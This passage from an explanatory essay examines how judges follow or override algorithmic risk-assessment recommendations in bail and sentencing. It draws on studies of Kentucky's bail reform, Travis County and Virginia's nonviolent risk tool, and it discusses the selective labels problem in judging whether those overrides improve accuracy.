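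Before the reform, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail. The reform raised that rate by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants with a score of 0, it rose 14.8 points from 60 percent. For those with a score of 13, it rose 10.1 points from 18 percent, which was a much larger relative increase.

The recommendation changed about 15 decisions in every 100, but even after this increase, judges required money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. An evaluator who saw only the override rate would probably conclude that the recommendation had not influenced them.

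### Thirteen points and fourteen points

Albright's second method compares defendants with nearly identical risk scores. A pretrial officer asked 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. After June 2011, judges received a recommendation for lenient bail for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14. Judges heard only the risk level, so Albright had to rebuild the scores from the recorded answers.

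After the reform, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below this cut-off than just above it. Judges gave lenient bail to only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14, so an evaluator without data from before the reform might conclude that the recommendation raised the rate by about 80 percent.

The recommendation does not explain all of the gap at a score of 14, because two other things also change there. The judge hears "high" instead of "moderate", and the share of defendants with a felony conviction jumps from about 40 to 60 percent. Both changes were also present before June 2011, when no recommendation existed, and the gap was then 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the later gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40 percent. This method is called differences-in-discontinuities because it takes the difference between two jumps at the same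 cut-off.

| Cut-off | Gap in lenient bail before the reform | Gap after the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of the 6.2 points could come from some judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate how often judges had already been using the level. Defendants on either side of that cut-off always received the same recommendation, or none, so the gap there reflects only the difference between hearing "low" and hearing "moderate". If judges react to the level in the same way whenever they use it, the ratio of the gap before the reform to the gap after it (7.9 to 9.9) implies that they had used the level in about 80 percent of cases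 before it became compulsory.

In the other 20 percent, the reform introduced the level and the recommendation together. Call the effect of the recommendation *R* and the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" *L*. Then:

- The change at the upper cut-off is *R* + 0.2*L* = 6.2 points.
- The earlier gap there is 0.8*L* plus the effect of felony records, which together make 6.5 points.
- Felony records presumably don't make judges more lenient, so *L* is at most 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points.
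- *R* is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

On a base of 16 percent, that means the recommendation itself made lenient bail roughly 30 to 40 percent more common for defendants near the cut-off. This increase is not a share of the first method's 50 percent effect, which covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The two figures are easy to confuse, and *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, gives the 50 percent figure for defendants just below the cut-off.

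The lower bound depends heavily on the estimate that judges used the level 80 percent of the time, which comes from less than three months of early cases. If they had used it only half the time, the same formulas would give a lower bound of about zero. The calculation also assumes that judges used the level equally often at both cut-offs.

### When the risk level told judges nothing new

For this reason, Albright's other check may be more convincing. It covers people arrested for misdemeanors who scored 0, about 7 percent of cases. They had no convictions, no pending charges and no missed court dates. A judge hearing such a case over the phone can tell that the risk is low without a label, so this check depends little on whether judges used risk levels before the reform.

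Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, from 66 percent, which should not have happened if recommendations work only by telling judges about risk. A third of these defendants had faced money bail despite having none of the risk factors on the tool's list, and the recommendation reduced that share by almost half.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judge's liability, in the sense of blame and not of lawsuits. Her model assumes that a judge weighs two costs. Lenient bail costs the judge something if the defendant then misses court or commits a crime, because the decision looks like a mistake. Money bail costs the judge something if the defendant stays in jail, but nobody can tell whether that was a mistake. The judge requires money when

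(chance of misconduct) × (blame for misconduct) > (chance of staying in jail) × (cost of jailing someone).

In an invented example, a judge gives blame a weight of 10 and jailing someone a weight of 2, and half of those given money bail stay in jail. The right-hand side is half of 2, or 1, so she requires money from anyone whose chance of misconduct exceeds 10 percent. If the legislature then recommends lenient bail, she can say that she followed the law. If that cuts the weight of blame to 5, her threshold rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent chance of misconduct now gets lenient bail, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

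Some outside evidence fits this account. Albright cites reporting from New York City, where judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after someone given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. The judges Esthappan interviewed also used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures.

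The test on obvious cases is good evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk. It is weaker evidence that judges follow them to avoid blame, because Albright compared only two theories and did not measure blame. Judges might have followed the default because they thought they should obey the law, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. They may also have learned how much risk the legislature considered acceptable, which is different from learning how risky a defendant is. A first-time misdemeanor defendant seems unlikely to cause a scandal, yet the effect on such cases was about as large as the average. That fits obedience or convenience at least as well as fear of blame.

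An evaluator could try to separate these explanations by comparing judges who face an election soon with judges who don't. If judges follow the recommendation to avoid blame, it should have more influence on those who face an election soon. If they follow it for convenience, asking for a longer written justification when they depart from it should increase compliance, even in cases voters will never hear about.

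### Why a large change in bail freed few people

The two studies look less contradictory given that they measured different outcomes. Albright measured whether judges required money bail, while the figures from Stevenson and Doleac measure whether defendants were released, which includes those who paid bail.

For some defendants, the type of bail determines whether they stay in jail before trial. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A defendant with savings might have paid the same bail and been released.

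Together, the two studies give a rough picture of 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants. The picture is rough because the studies used different samples, and it assumes that everyone who got lenient bail went home.

| Of 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Got lenient bail and left jail | 31 | 46 |
| Faced money bail at first but left jail | 32 | 21 |
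| Stayed in jail | 37 | 33 |

For every 100 people, 15 more got lenient bail, but only four more left jail. If those 15 had been typical of people facing money bail, about eight of them would otherwise have stayed in jail, and the release rate would have risen by eight percentage points. So judges may have given lenient bail mostly to people who would have managed to pay. It may also have become harder for those who still faced money bail to get out, for example because judges set higher amounts.

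Kentucky's procedure could also have narrowed the difference. If a defendant had not paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer told the court, and the judge could change the terms. Some people whom judges would have released anyway may therefore have received lenient bail a day earlier. Each would appear as a change in Albright's data on first decisions, but not in a measure of eventual release.

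The reform still helped defendants who would have paid bail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants can't pay a bondsman a fee to put up the full amount. But the reform did much less to achieve the legislature's goal of emptier jails than the change in bail decisions suggests.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

A recommendation can also help one group more than another. In slides on the Kentucky reform, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Criminal Legal News reports that research from 2019 found this pattern among moderate-risk defendants, and quotes Stevenson as saying that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

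Judges could know a defendant's race even though they decided by telephone. Albright listened to eight sample calls on the state's pretrial website in 2019, and nobody stated the defendant's race. But a name can suggest race, especially along with the county, and at the time of the reform, the forms available to judges also listed race and ethnicity. Kentucky has since removed both from the forms.

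A statewide racial gap can arise because judges treat Black and white defendants differently in the same courtroom, or because Black defendants more often come before judges who reject the default for everyone. The second explanation is plausible in Kentucky because Stevenson and Doleac found that some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did.

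In an invented example, the judges in each county treat Black and white defendants exactly alike:

| | White defendants with lenient bail | Black defendants with lenient bail |
|---|---|---|
| County A, where judges follow the default 60% of the time | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| County B, where judges follow it 30% of the time | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Both counties | 69 of 140 (49%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

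To separate the two sources, an evaluator should compare defendants with the same score and similar charges who came before the same judge. If the gap disappears, the judges are probably not treating these defendants differently by race. Black defendants in the state would still have benefited less from the reform, but the remedy would be to address resistance to the default in the counties where it occurs, rather than to train every judge about bias.

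### How long the effect lasted

Albright's data end in June 2013. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the reporters. The overall release rate rose less and fell back sooner. Stevenson and Doleac write that within a couple of years it was below its level before the reform.

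It is unclear why. If recommendations protect judges from blame, the protection should have lasted as long as the law did, unless judges learned that it was weaker than they had hoped. Old habits may also have returned once the training and publicity ended, especially since judges could override the default with a few spoken words. The Public Safety Assessment replaced Kentucky's own tool in July 2013, so results from later years reflect both any fading and the effects of the new tool. The mix of arrests may have changed as well.

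The effect was even shorter-lived in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. The county had no research-based risk score until January 14, 2013. Sloan and colleagues describe how it switched overnight, without announcing the date, to scoring more than three-quarters of the people booked into its jail. The score was based on facts such as age, employment, drug abuse and earlier missed court dates. Pretrial officers often added a recommendation, which they passed on to a judge if they favoured release.

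The researchers used the same kind of design as Hausman's study of ICE. Defendants couldn't have timed their arrests around an unpublished date, and the number of bookings did not jump. The researchers also ran 21 checks for sudden changes in defendants' characteristics, such as age or criminal history. Two checks found statistically significant differences, about as many as chance would produce, and both differences were close to zero.

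In the published version, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) report that bonds requiring no money increased by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. Neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

These results cover everyone booked after the change, including about a quarter who never received a score, so the effect on those who did was probably somewhat larger. The design can't separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation, because Travis County introduced both at once.

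The initial effect on bail was much larger in Kentucky than in Travis County, possibly because Kentucky law made the recommendation a default that judges had to give a reason to reject. Travis County's judges may also have had less room to change, because the county had started trying to reduce pretrial detention earlier than most of Texas.

Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 studies found only weak evidence that risk tools reduce detention. Such an average is hard to apply to a particular court because it can combine tools that came with a legal default and tools that came with no advice. A study's result can also depend on its timing. A study in Travis County would have counted as a success if it had stopped after six weeks, but as a failure if it had begun in the third month.

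## Telling a different aim from a mistake: sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges, unlike bail judges, may lawfully consider more than risk. They can also weigh what punishment the offender deserves, the offender's youth and remorse, and whether treatment would help. A judge may therefore override a recommendation without doubting the prediction behind it.

In a hypothetical case, two judges each give probation to a 20-year-old convicted of theft, although the tool did not recommend it. About 35 percent of people with his score are convicted of another felony within three years. The first judge accepts that figure but thinks a 20-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft. The second puts the risk at 15 percent because the man has just found steady work. The court's database records both decisions as identical overrides. If 35 percent of men with his score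 who have just found steady work do reoffend, only the second judge has made a mistake about risk.

Legal theorists disagree about how much a defendant's risk of reoffending should affect the sentence. A strict retributivist punishes in proportion to blame for the past crime and would ignore the risk score, while a utilitarian punishes to prevent future crime. Most uses of risk tools at sentencing follow a compromise called "limiting retributivism", which Garrett and Monahan credit to Norval Morris. Blame sets an upper limit on the sentence, and the judge may consider risk below that limit. Two judges who share this theory can still disagree about where the limit lies for a 20-year-old.

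Appeals don't show how a judge balanced these aims. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) discusses *Brooks v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 Virginia case in which a risk score had lengthened the recommended sentence. The Court of Appeals upheld the sentence because the trial judge had full discretion to set a sentence between the legal limits of two and ten years. The court did not examine how much the score had influenced the trial judge.

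### A box on the cover sheet

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders to other punishments, and its new Sentencing Commission built a tool to identify which offenders to divert. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, courts across the state began using the Nonviolent Risk Assessment on July 1, 2002. It is separate from the instrument that Virginia's pretrial officers complete.

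The tool covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheet after conviction. The original version gave points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The commission developed it from a sample of 1,500 past offenders to predict whether someone would be convicted of a new felony within three years. A later revision dropped employment and marital status.

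If the total score falls below a cutoff, the judge sees a tick on the cover sheet beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score is on a later page, without an estimate of the chance of reoffending. For someone facing up to a year in jail, an alternative means probation or another sentence without custody. For someone facing prison, it can also mean a shorter term in a local jail. Judges gave jail time to 48 percent of the people they diverted from state prison in 2016.

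The guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside the recommended range has to give written reasons. The tick only widens that range, so a judge who sees it and imposes the usual prison term has still complied and doesn't have to explain why. An evaluator then has no written reason to examine. Some judges may have thought that following the tick counted as a departure from the guidelines. The commission proposed printing on the cover sheet that it does not, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report*.

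### Wide differences between judges

Garrett and Monahan obtained the commission's data for fiscal year 2016, which included completed assessments for 7,416 people. Their percentages give roughly these counts:

| | Alternative sentence | No alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended an alternative | 1,430 | 1,980 | 3,410 |
| Tool did not recommend one | 940 | 3,060 | 4,000 |

Judges rejected 58 percent of the tool's recommendations for an alternative sentence, yet 32 percent of all assessed offenders received one, which is more than the state's original goal. About four in ten of those alternative sentences went to people the tool had not recommended for one. Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 61 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 51 percent that would have matched if judges had given the same number of alternative sentences without regard to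 risk.

Judges and circuits varied widely around the average. Among 99 judges, the share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative ranged from 7 to 85 percent. With 30 such cases per judge, chance alone could easily produce rates from about 23 to 59 percent, but it is a poor explanation for rates of 7 or 85 percent. Among circuits with at least 40 eligible defendants, rates ranged from 22 to 67 percent.

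To find out why, Garrett and Monahan surveyed the state's circuit judges, and 85 of them (53 percent) replied. A strong majority agreed that sentencing in these cases should take account of risk and said they usually considered the tool's result. About 12 percent were uncomfortable with the tool or preferred their own judgment. One of them reported paying little attention to the worksheets and compared using them to consulting a psychic.

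The most common complaint was about treatment. Seventy percent of the judges called local programmes less than adequate, and another 5 percent called them virtually non-existent. *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews, also lists programme availability as a factor in how judges use the tool.

Garrett and Monahan checked this explanation against records of mental health and drug treatment in each circuit. The chance of an alternative sentence without jail was 44 percent where services were scarcest and 71 percent where they were most plentiful. Both percentages are too high to describe all low-risk offenders, because only 42 percent of them received any alternative. If the percentages describe only those who did, they are better evidence that the availability of treatment affects which alternative a judge chooses than that it affects whether the judge follows the recommendation. Circuits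 that spend more on treatment may also have more lenient judges.

### What changed after the tool arrived

The 2016 figures include no comparison with sentencing before the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) made that comparison in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* by combining two research designs, which they explain in a 2019 working paper of the same title.

First, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff, who got the tick, with people just above it, who did not. This regression discontinuity works only if nobody changes scores to move people across the cutoff, as one of Virginia's pretrial officers admitted doing with a different instrument. They found no jump at the cutoff in age, race, sex, criminal record or recommended sentence, which suggests that manipulation was not a serious problem here. The tick clearly affected sentencing,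 since people who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

But a gap at the cutoff could mean that judges became more lenient toward people with a tick or harsher toward people without one. The second design was a differences-in-differences comparison of eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002, using about 65,000 cases. If the tick had only added leniency, incarceration of eligible defendants should have fallen relative to everyone else. The study's *Online Appendix* (2023) instead reports an increase of 1.0 percentage point from a base of 79 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

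Judges had apparently treated a missing tick as advice too, in favor of incarceration. In an invented example, judges without the tool lock up 36 of 46 low-risk people and 44 of 54 others, or 80 in all. With the tool, they lock up 34 low-risk people and 46 others, which is still 80. An evaluator who compared only people on either side of the cutoff would have wrongly credited the tool with reducing incarceration.

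Stevenson and Doleac also found no detectable drop in crime, though moving prison beds from lower-risk to higher-risk people should have prevented some. The share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points from about 19 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, could change the recommended range only by raising the top of it for people with high scores. In *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences rose for sexual assault but, unexpectedly, fell for rape. Several judges had told them that a low score protects judges from blame if someone reoffends after a lenient sentence. This could explain the fall, but they did not test it directly.

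The nonviolent tool's influence also faded. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell gradually from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. This decline is weaker evidence than the shrinking gap, because the commission raised the cutoff by three points in July 2004, which put somewhat riskier people into the low-risk group. As in Kentucky, the effect of training may have faded, or judges may have found that they learned little from the tool.

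### Two override rates, several ways to count them

Most of the recommendations for diversion failed to persuade, whichever data one uses. The rate in the other direction is less stable:

| Source | Recommended for diversion but not diverted | Diverted without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Doleac, 2019 working paper | 56% | 16% |
| Stevenson and Doleac, as Hausman reports them | 57% | 27% |
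| Garrett and Monahan, fiscal year 2016 | 58% | 23% |

Hausman gives the middle pair in his article on immigration detention. The definition of diversion may explain some of the disagreement, because a shorter jail term counts as diversion for one defendant but ordinary punishment for another.

Attributing these overrides to judges alone is also a simplification. Juries set the sentence in about 2 percent of Virginia's felony convictions, and judges did so after a trial in about 10 percent. The rest were guilty pleas, many with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defence had already negotiated. A judge who rejects such a deal must hand the case to another judge. In the early years, officials completed the worksheet for only about 70 percent of the people who appeared eligible, and commission staff said officials were more likely to skip it when a plea agreement fixed the sentence.

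Another analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions appears to contradict the finding of no benefit. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation made low-risk people more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Total incarceration could still have stayed the same if people without a recommendation were incarcerated more often.

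The lead researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, also concluded that following the tool reduces reoffending. Among people whom the tool recommended for an alternative, about 14 percent reoffended if the judge agreed and nearly 26 percent if the judge locked them up. Ho takes this as evidence that the judges who disagreed were wrong. But those judges may have used facts that the worksheet leaves out to pick the riskier people in the low-risk group, in which case the same percentages would be evidence that they were right. The comparison alone can't establish whether the people locked up were already more likely to reoffend or became so because they were locked up.

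### Youth as a risk and youth as an excuse

Age is the clearest example of a difference between judges' aims and the tool's. In the original instrument, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms of incarceration added only nine. Young people reoffend more, so a formula that predicts crime will rate them as risky. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they see immature and impulsive people as less to blame.

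Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence. Judges diverted those under 23 more often than older people by 6 or 7 percentage points. That held for people with a tick and for people without one, even though judges diverted only 16 percent of the latter group overall. A fuller comparison in the online appendix, which also allows for differences between judges, gives these results for sentence length:

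| Defendant | Sentence, compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | About 23% shorter |
| Female | About 12% shorter |
| Unemployed | About 7% shorter |
| Black | About 13% longer |

If judges departed from the tool because they could predict risk better, their departures should agree with a more accurate prediction. Stevenson and Doleac used machine learning on the court records to build an alternative score, and found no sign that judges were following anything like it. They conclude that judges were showing mercy toward the young, women and people without work. This conclusion is reasonable but indirect, because nobody recorded what the judges believed about each person's risk. A judge who was lenient with a 20-year-old may have been predicting, perhaps wrongly, that most people that age will soon grow out of crime.

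A judge might also spare young people prison because it could make them more likely to reoffend. The data give this little support. People just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. The estimates for people under 23 were in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

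The same conflict arises with other tools, sometimes less visibly. Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin reverse-engineered the violence score in COMPAS, the commercial tool, and attributed roughly 60 percent of it to age, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018). A judge who reads "high risk" may picture a hardened offender when the label mostly means that the defendant is 19. The judge could then punish him more for his youth, which would normally count in his favour. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin warn that judges often can't see this because the formula is secret.

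The leniency also limits what any tool can achieve. If judges won't treat youth as a main reason to imprison someone, a score that depends heavily on age can't change many of their decisions. Researchers who count each lenient sentence for a young person as a failed prediction will overestimate how many mistakes judges make, and so how much crime an algorithm could prevent.

A more sophisticated formula would not have helped much either. Virginia's points table had an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The machine learning version, which used more inputs, including race, reached 0.591. Stevenson and Doleac think the figures are low partly because everyone in the sample had committed a similar, fairly minor offence, which leaves few easy comparisons between offenders.

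### If judges had obeyed the tool

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated strict adherence. In the working paper's main simulation, everyone with a tick avoids custody. Everyone else gets a sentence that a second algorithm predicts from only the risk score and the guidelines' recommended sentence.

The published abstract reports less incarceration overall but longer sentences for youth. According to the working paper, the chance of incarceration for people under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants without judges' discretion. It rose by 4 points after the tool was adopted, so discretion shielded the young from most of the effect. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the published version as also counting "a small increase in recidivism" among the costs.

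For Black defendants, the simulated increase relative to white defendants was 3.7 points. This increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant in simulations where low-risk people facing prison went to jail for six or twelve months instead of going free. The increase for young people remained in every version of the simulation. Before the tool, judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly than white defendants but were lenient to young people. Following the formula, which had its own racial gap, would therefore have changed less for Black defendants than for young people.

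The simulation assumes that two people with the same score and the same recommended sentence receive the same sentence. Virginia's policy doesn't require this. A judge might give 6 months to a 20-year-old with a short record and 14 months to a 35-year-old with a long one, even though both score just above the cutoff and have a recommended sentence of 12 months. If they had to receive the same sentence, both might get 10 months, which adds four months for the 20-year-old although the tool made no recommendation about either man. Part of the simulated harm to young people therefore comes from removing the judge's discretion over everyone for whom the tool makes no recommendation.

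Even the benefit depends on such choices. Across four alternative versions in the online appendix, the effect on incarceration ranges from a 19-percentage-point decrease to a 5-point increase. The increase occurs when low-risk people facing prison get a year in jail and people without a tick get the average sentence for their score. This increase may be partly an artefact, because an average that mixes probation with prison terms is almost never zero.

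Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the gap between Black and white defendants, though they couldn't rule out a moderate widening. But among the half of judges who relied most on the tool, as measured by the jump at the cutoff, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because these judges more often spared white defendants with high scores. Judges who respond strongly to a tool may be unusual in other ways, so the result doesn't predict what would happen if other judges followed it more closely. It is still a reason to check for the same problem in other courts.

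### Experiments on what a score does to judgment

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan used invented sentencing cases to test how risk information affects practising judges. According to Stevenson and Doleac's working paper, the information widened the gap between poor and better-off defendants, possibly because it triggered stereotypes about poor people. This effect differs from bias in the formula, because the same score can move a judge in opposite directions for a poor defendant and a richer one.

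Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a similar pattern by race, but not among judges. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each to estimate the chance that 25 real defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. Half the design withheld the tool's prediction. For each defendant, they measured its influence as

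(average estimate with the tool − average estimate without it) / (tool's prediction − average estimate without it).

If people guess 30 percent unaided and 40 percent after seeing the tool's prediction of 50 percent, they have moved 10 of the 20 points toward it, so the tool's influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means people ignored the tool, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. When the tool's prediction was higher than people's unaided guess, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to predict a higher figure than the tool did when the defendant was Black. Even with the tool's help, they predicted less accurately than the tool alone.

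Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and had nothing else to weigh, so mercy can't explain any of these departures. That makes the experiment a good test of prediction error, but it can't show whether a score makes a judge care less about youth or remorse. To test that, an evaluator could give judges invented cases and ask them to estimate the chance of reoffending, rate how much blame the offender deserves, and choose a sentence. If judges who see the score give the same estimates and blame ratings as judges who don't, but choose harsher sentences, the score has changed how much weight they put on risk.

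A score doesn't have to distract officials from other facts. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, among child-protection workers deciding which families to investigate. Workers who could consult a risk score paid more attention to facts it did not contain, such as what was new in the latest report. Their decisions had real consequences, unlike those in the other two experiments, but they worked in teams and had helped to design the tool, advantages that a judge who finds a tick on a form does not have.

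A recent study design from college admissions would suit the dispute over age. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) varied which of two equally defensible algorithmic inputs a reviewer saw for the same application. A sentencing commission could likewise build two formulas of nearly equal accuracy, one giving much less weight to age, and randomly choose which result the judge sees. Any difference in sentences for 20-year-olds between the two groups would then come from the formula rather than the defendants.

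### Sorting the overrides

The Virginia studies already allow a rough sorting by pattern:

| Pattern | Likeliest explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentences for people under 23 with the same score | Different aim | Judges' own estimates of young people's risk |
| Low-risk people locked up where treatment is scarce | No practical alternative | Sentences before and after a new programme opens |
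| Longer sentences for Black defendants with the same score | Error or bias, since race is not a lawful aim | Comparisons within one judge's cases, using fuller files |
| Diversion of people without a tick | A mixture of aims, information and error | Stated reasons, then later convictions |

Individual cases need more information than courts now collect. A court could gather it for a random sample:

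1. Set aside cases in which the judge had no real choice, such as negotiated sentences, mandatory terms and full treatment programmes.
2. Before showing the judge the tick, ask for an estimate of the chance of a new felony conviction. Give the judge the tool's own percentage afterwards, so that the two can be compared.
3. After sentencing, ask for the main reason and for any fact about risk that the worksheet lacks.
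4. If the judge's estimate is close to the tool's, treat the override as a different aim. Then check that the aim is lawful and that the judge applies it evenly. A judge who cites youth for white 20-year-olds but not for Black ones has not given the real reason.
5. If the estimates differ, treat the override as a claim to better information and test it against what happened later.

In a hypothetical example of the last step, judges put 100 people without a tick on probation because they have steady jobs. The judges estimate that 15 percent will have a new felony conviction within three years, while the estimate from the tool's records is 35 percent. If 16 are convicted, the judges knew something useful, but if 34 are, the judges were wrong about what a job meant. A result of 25 would leave both estimates in doubt, and the court would need more cases.

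This test works only when a judge was more lenient than the algorithm recommended, because a prison sentence prevents most of the crimes that would have shown whether the judge or the algorithm was right. This is known as the selective labels problem.

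## Testing whether overrides make decisions more accurate

A judge who overrides a recommendation may have information the tool lacks, or may be wrong. Researchers can check such decisions against what defendants do after release, but they can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Overrides that are harsher than the recommendation, which made up nearly all the departures in Harris County, are therefore the hardest to check.

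### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court or commit a new offence. The misconduct rate among those she released is 20 percent, but that figure alone doesn't measure her skill. A colleague who released only the 40 people who looked safest might have a rate of 10 percent just from releasing fewer people. To compare the judge's predictions with the tool's, an evaluator has to hold the release rate fixed by ranking the same 100 people by risk score and asking what would have happened if the court had released the 70 with the lowest scores.

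| | Judge released | Judge detained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 lowest scores | 55, with 8 cases of misconduct | 15, outcomes unknown | 70 |
| 30 highest scores | 15, with 6 cases of misconduct | 15, outcomes unknown | 30 |
| Total | 70, with 14 cases of misconduct | 30, outcomes unknown | 100 |

The judge and the tool agree on releasing 55 of these people and detaining 15, but disagree about the other 30. The judge released 15 people with high scores, six of whom committed misconduct, and detained 15 people with low scores. The judge's overrides made the decisions more accurate if more than six of the detained people with low scores would have committed misconduct if released, and less accurate if fewer than six would have. Because these 15 people were in jail, that number is unknown, and the tool's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 11 percent (8 of 70) if none of them would have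 committed misconduct to 33 percent (23 of 70) if all of them would have.

The comparison depends on how the 15 people the judge detained would have behaved if released. If we assume they would have behaved like released people with similar scores, about two would have committed misconduct, and the tool's misconduct rate would be well below the judge's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Stevenson and Doleac made this kind of assumption in their simulation of Virginia sentencing. But the judge may have detained these 15 for reasons that the score leaves out, such as threats against a witness. If eight of them would have committed misconduct, the tool's rate would be 23 percent, which is higher than the judge's.

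Comparing the judge and the tool at the same release rate also avoids counting a policy disagreement as a mistake. A judge might accept the tool's ranking but release 70 people where the county's cutoff would release 84. She would override 14 recommendations, yet her misconduct rate would be the same as the tool's at 70 releases.

### An algorithm that beat judges in a simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known claim that an algorithm could outperform judges. It compared bail judges with a machine learning model trained on past cases. Because the court assigned cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of people whom lenient judges released therefore gave some indication of how the people whom strict judges detained would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most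 lenient judges detained, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

In the simulation, following the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. The extra defendants jailed by strict judges came from across the range of risk rather than mainly from the riskiest group.

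Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Using an algorithm's decisions in place of theirs where they made those mistakes improved the results, but replacing every decision had mixed effects that depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

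Both analyses compared a judge's decisions with those of an algorithm acting alone, so neither tested overrides. A judge who sees a score and can reject it might do better than either the judge or the algorithm alone.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested that possibility in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a bail instrument since the mid-2000s. The Review of Economic Studies has since accepted the paper, and the accepted version's abstract keeps the main results. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

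The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 on the second score, which was about 16 percent of cases. Judges rejected 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release, for an overall override rate of 18 percent. The tool still influenced their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

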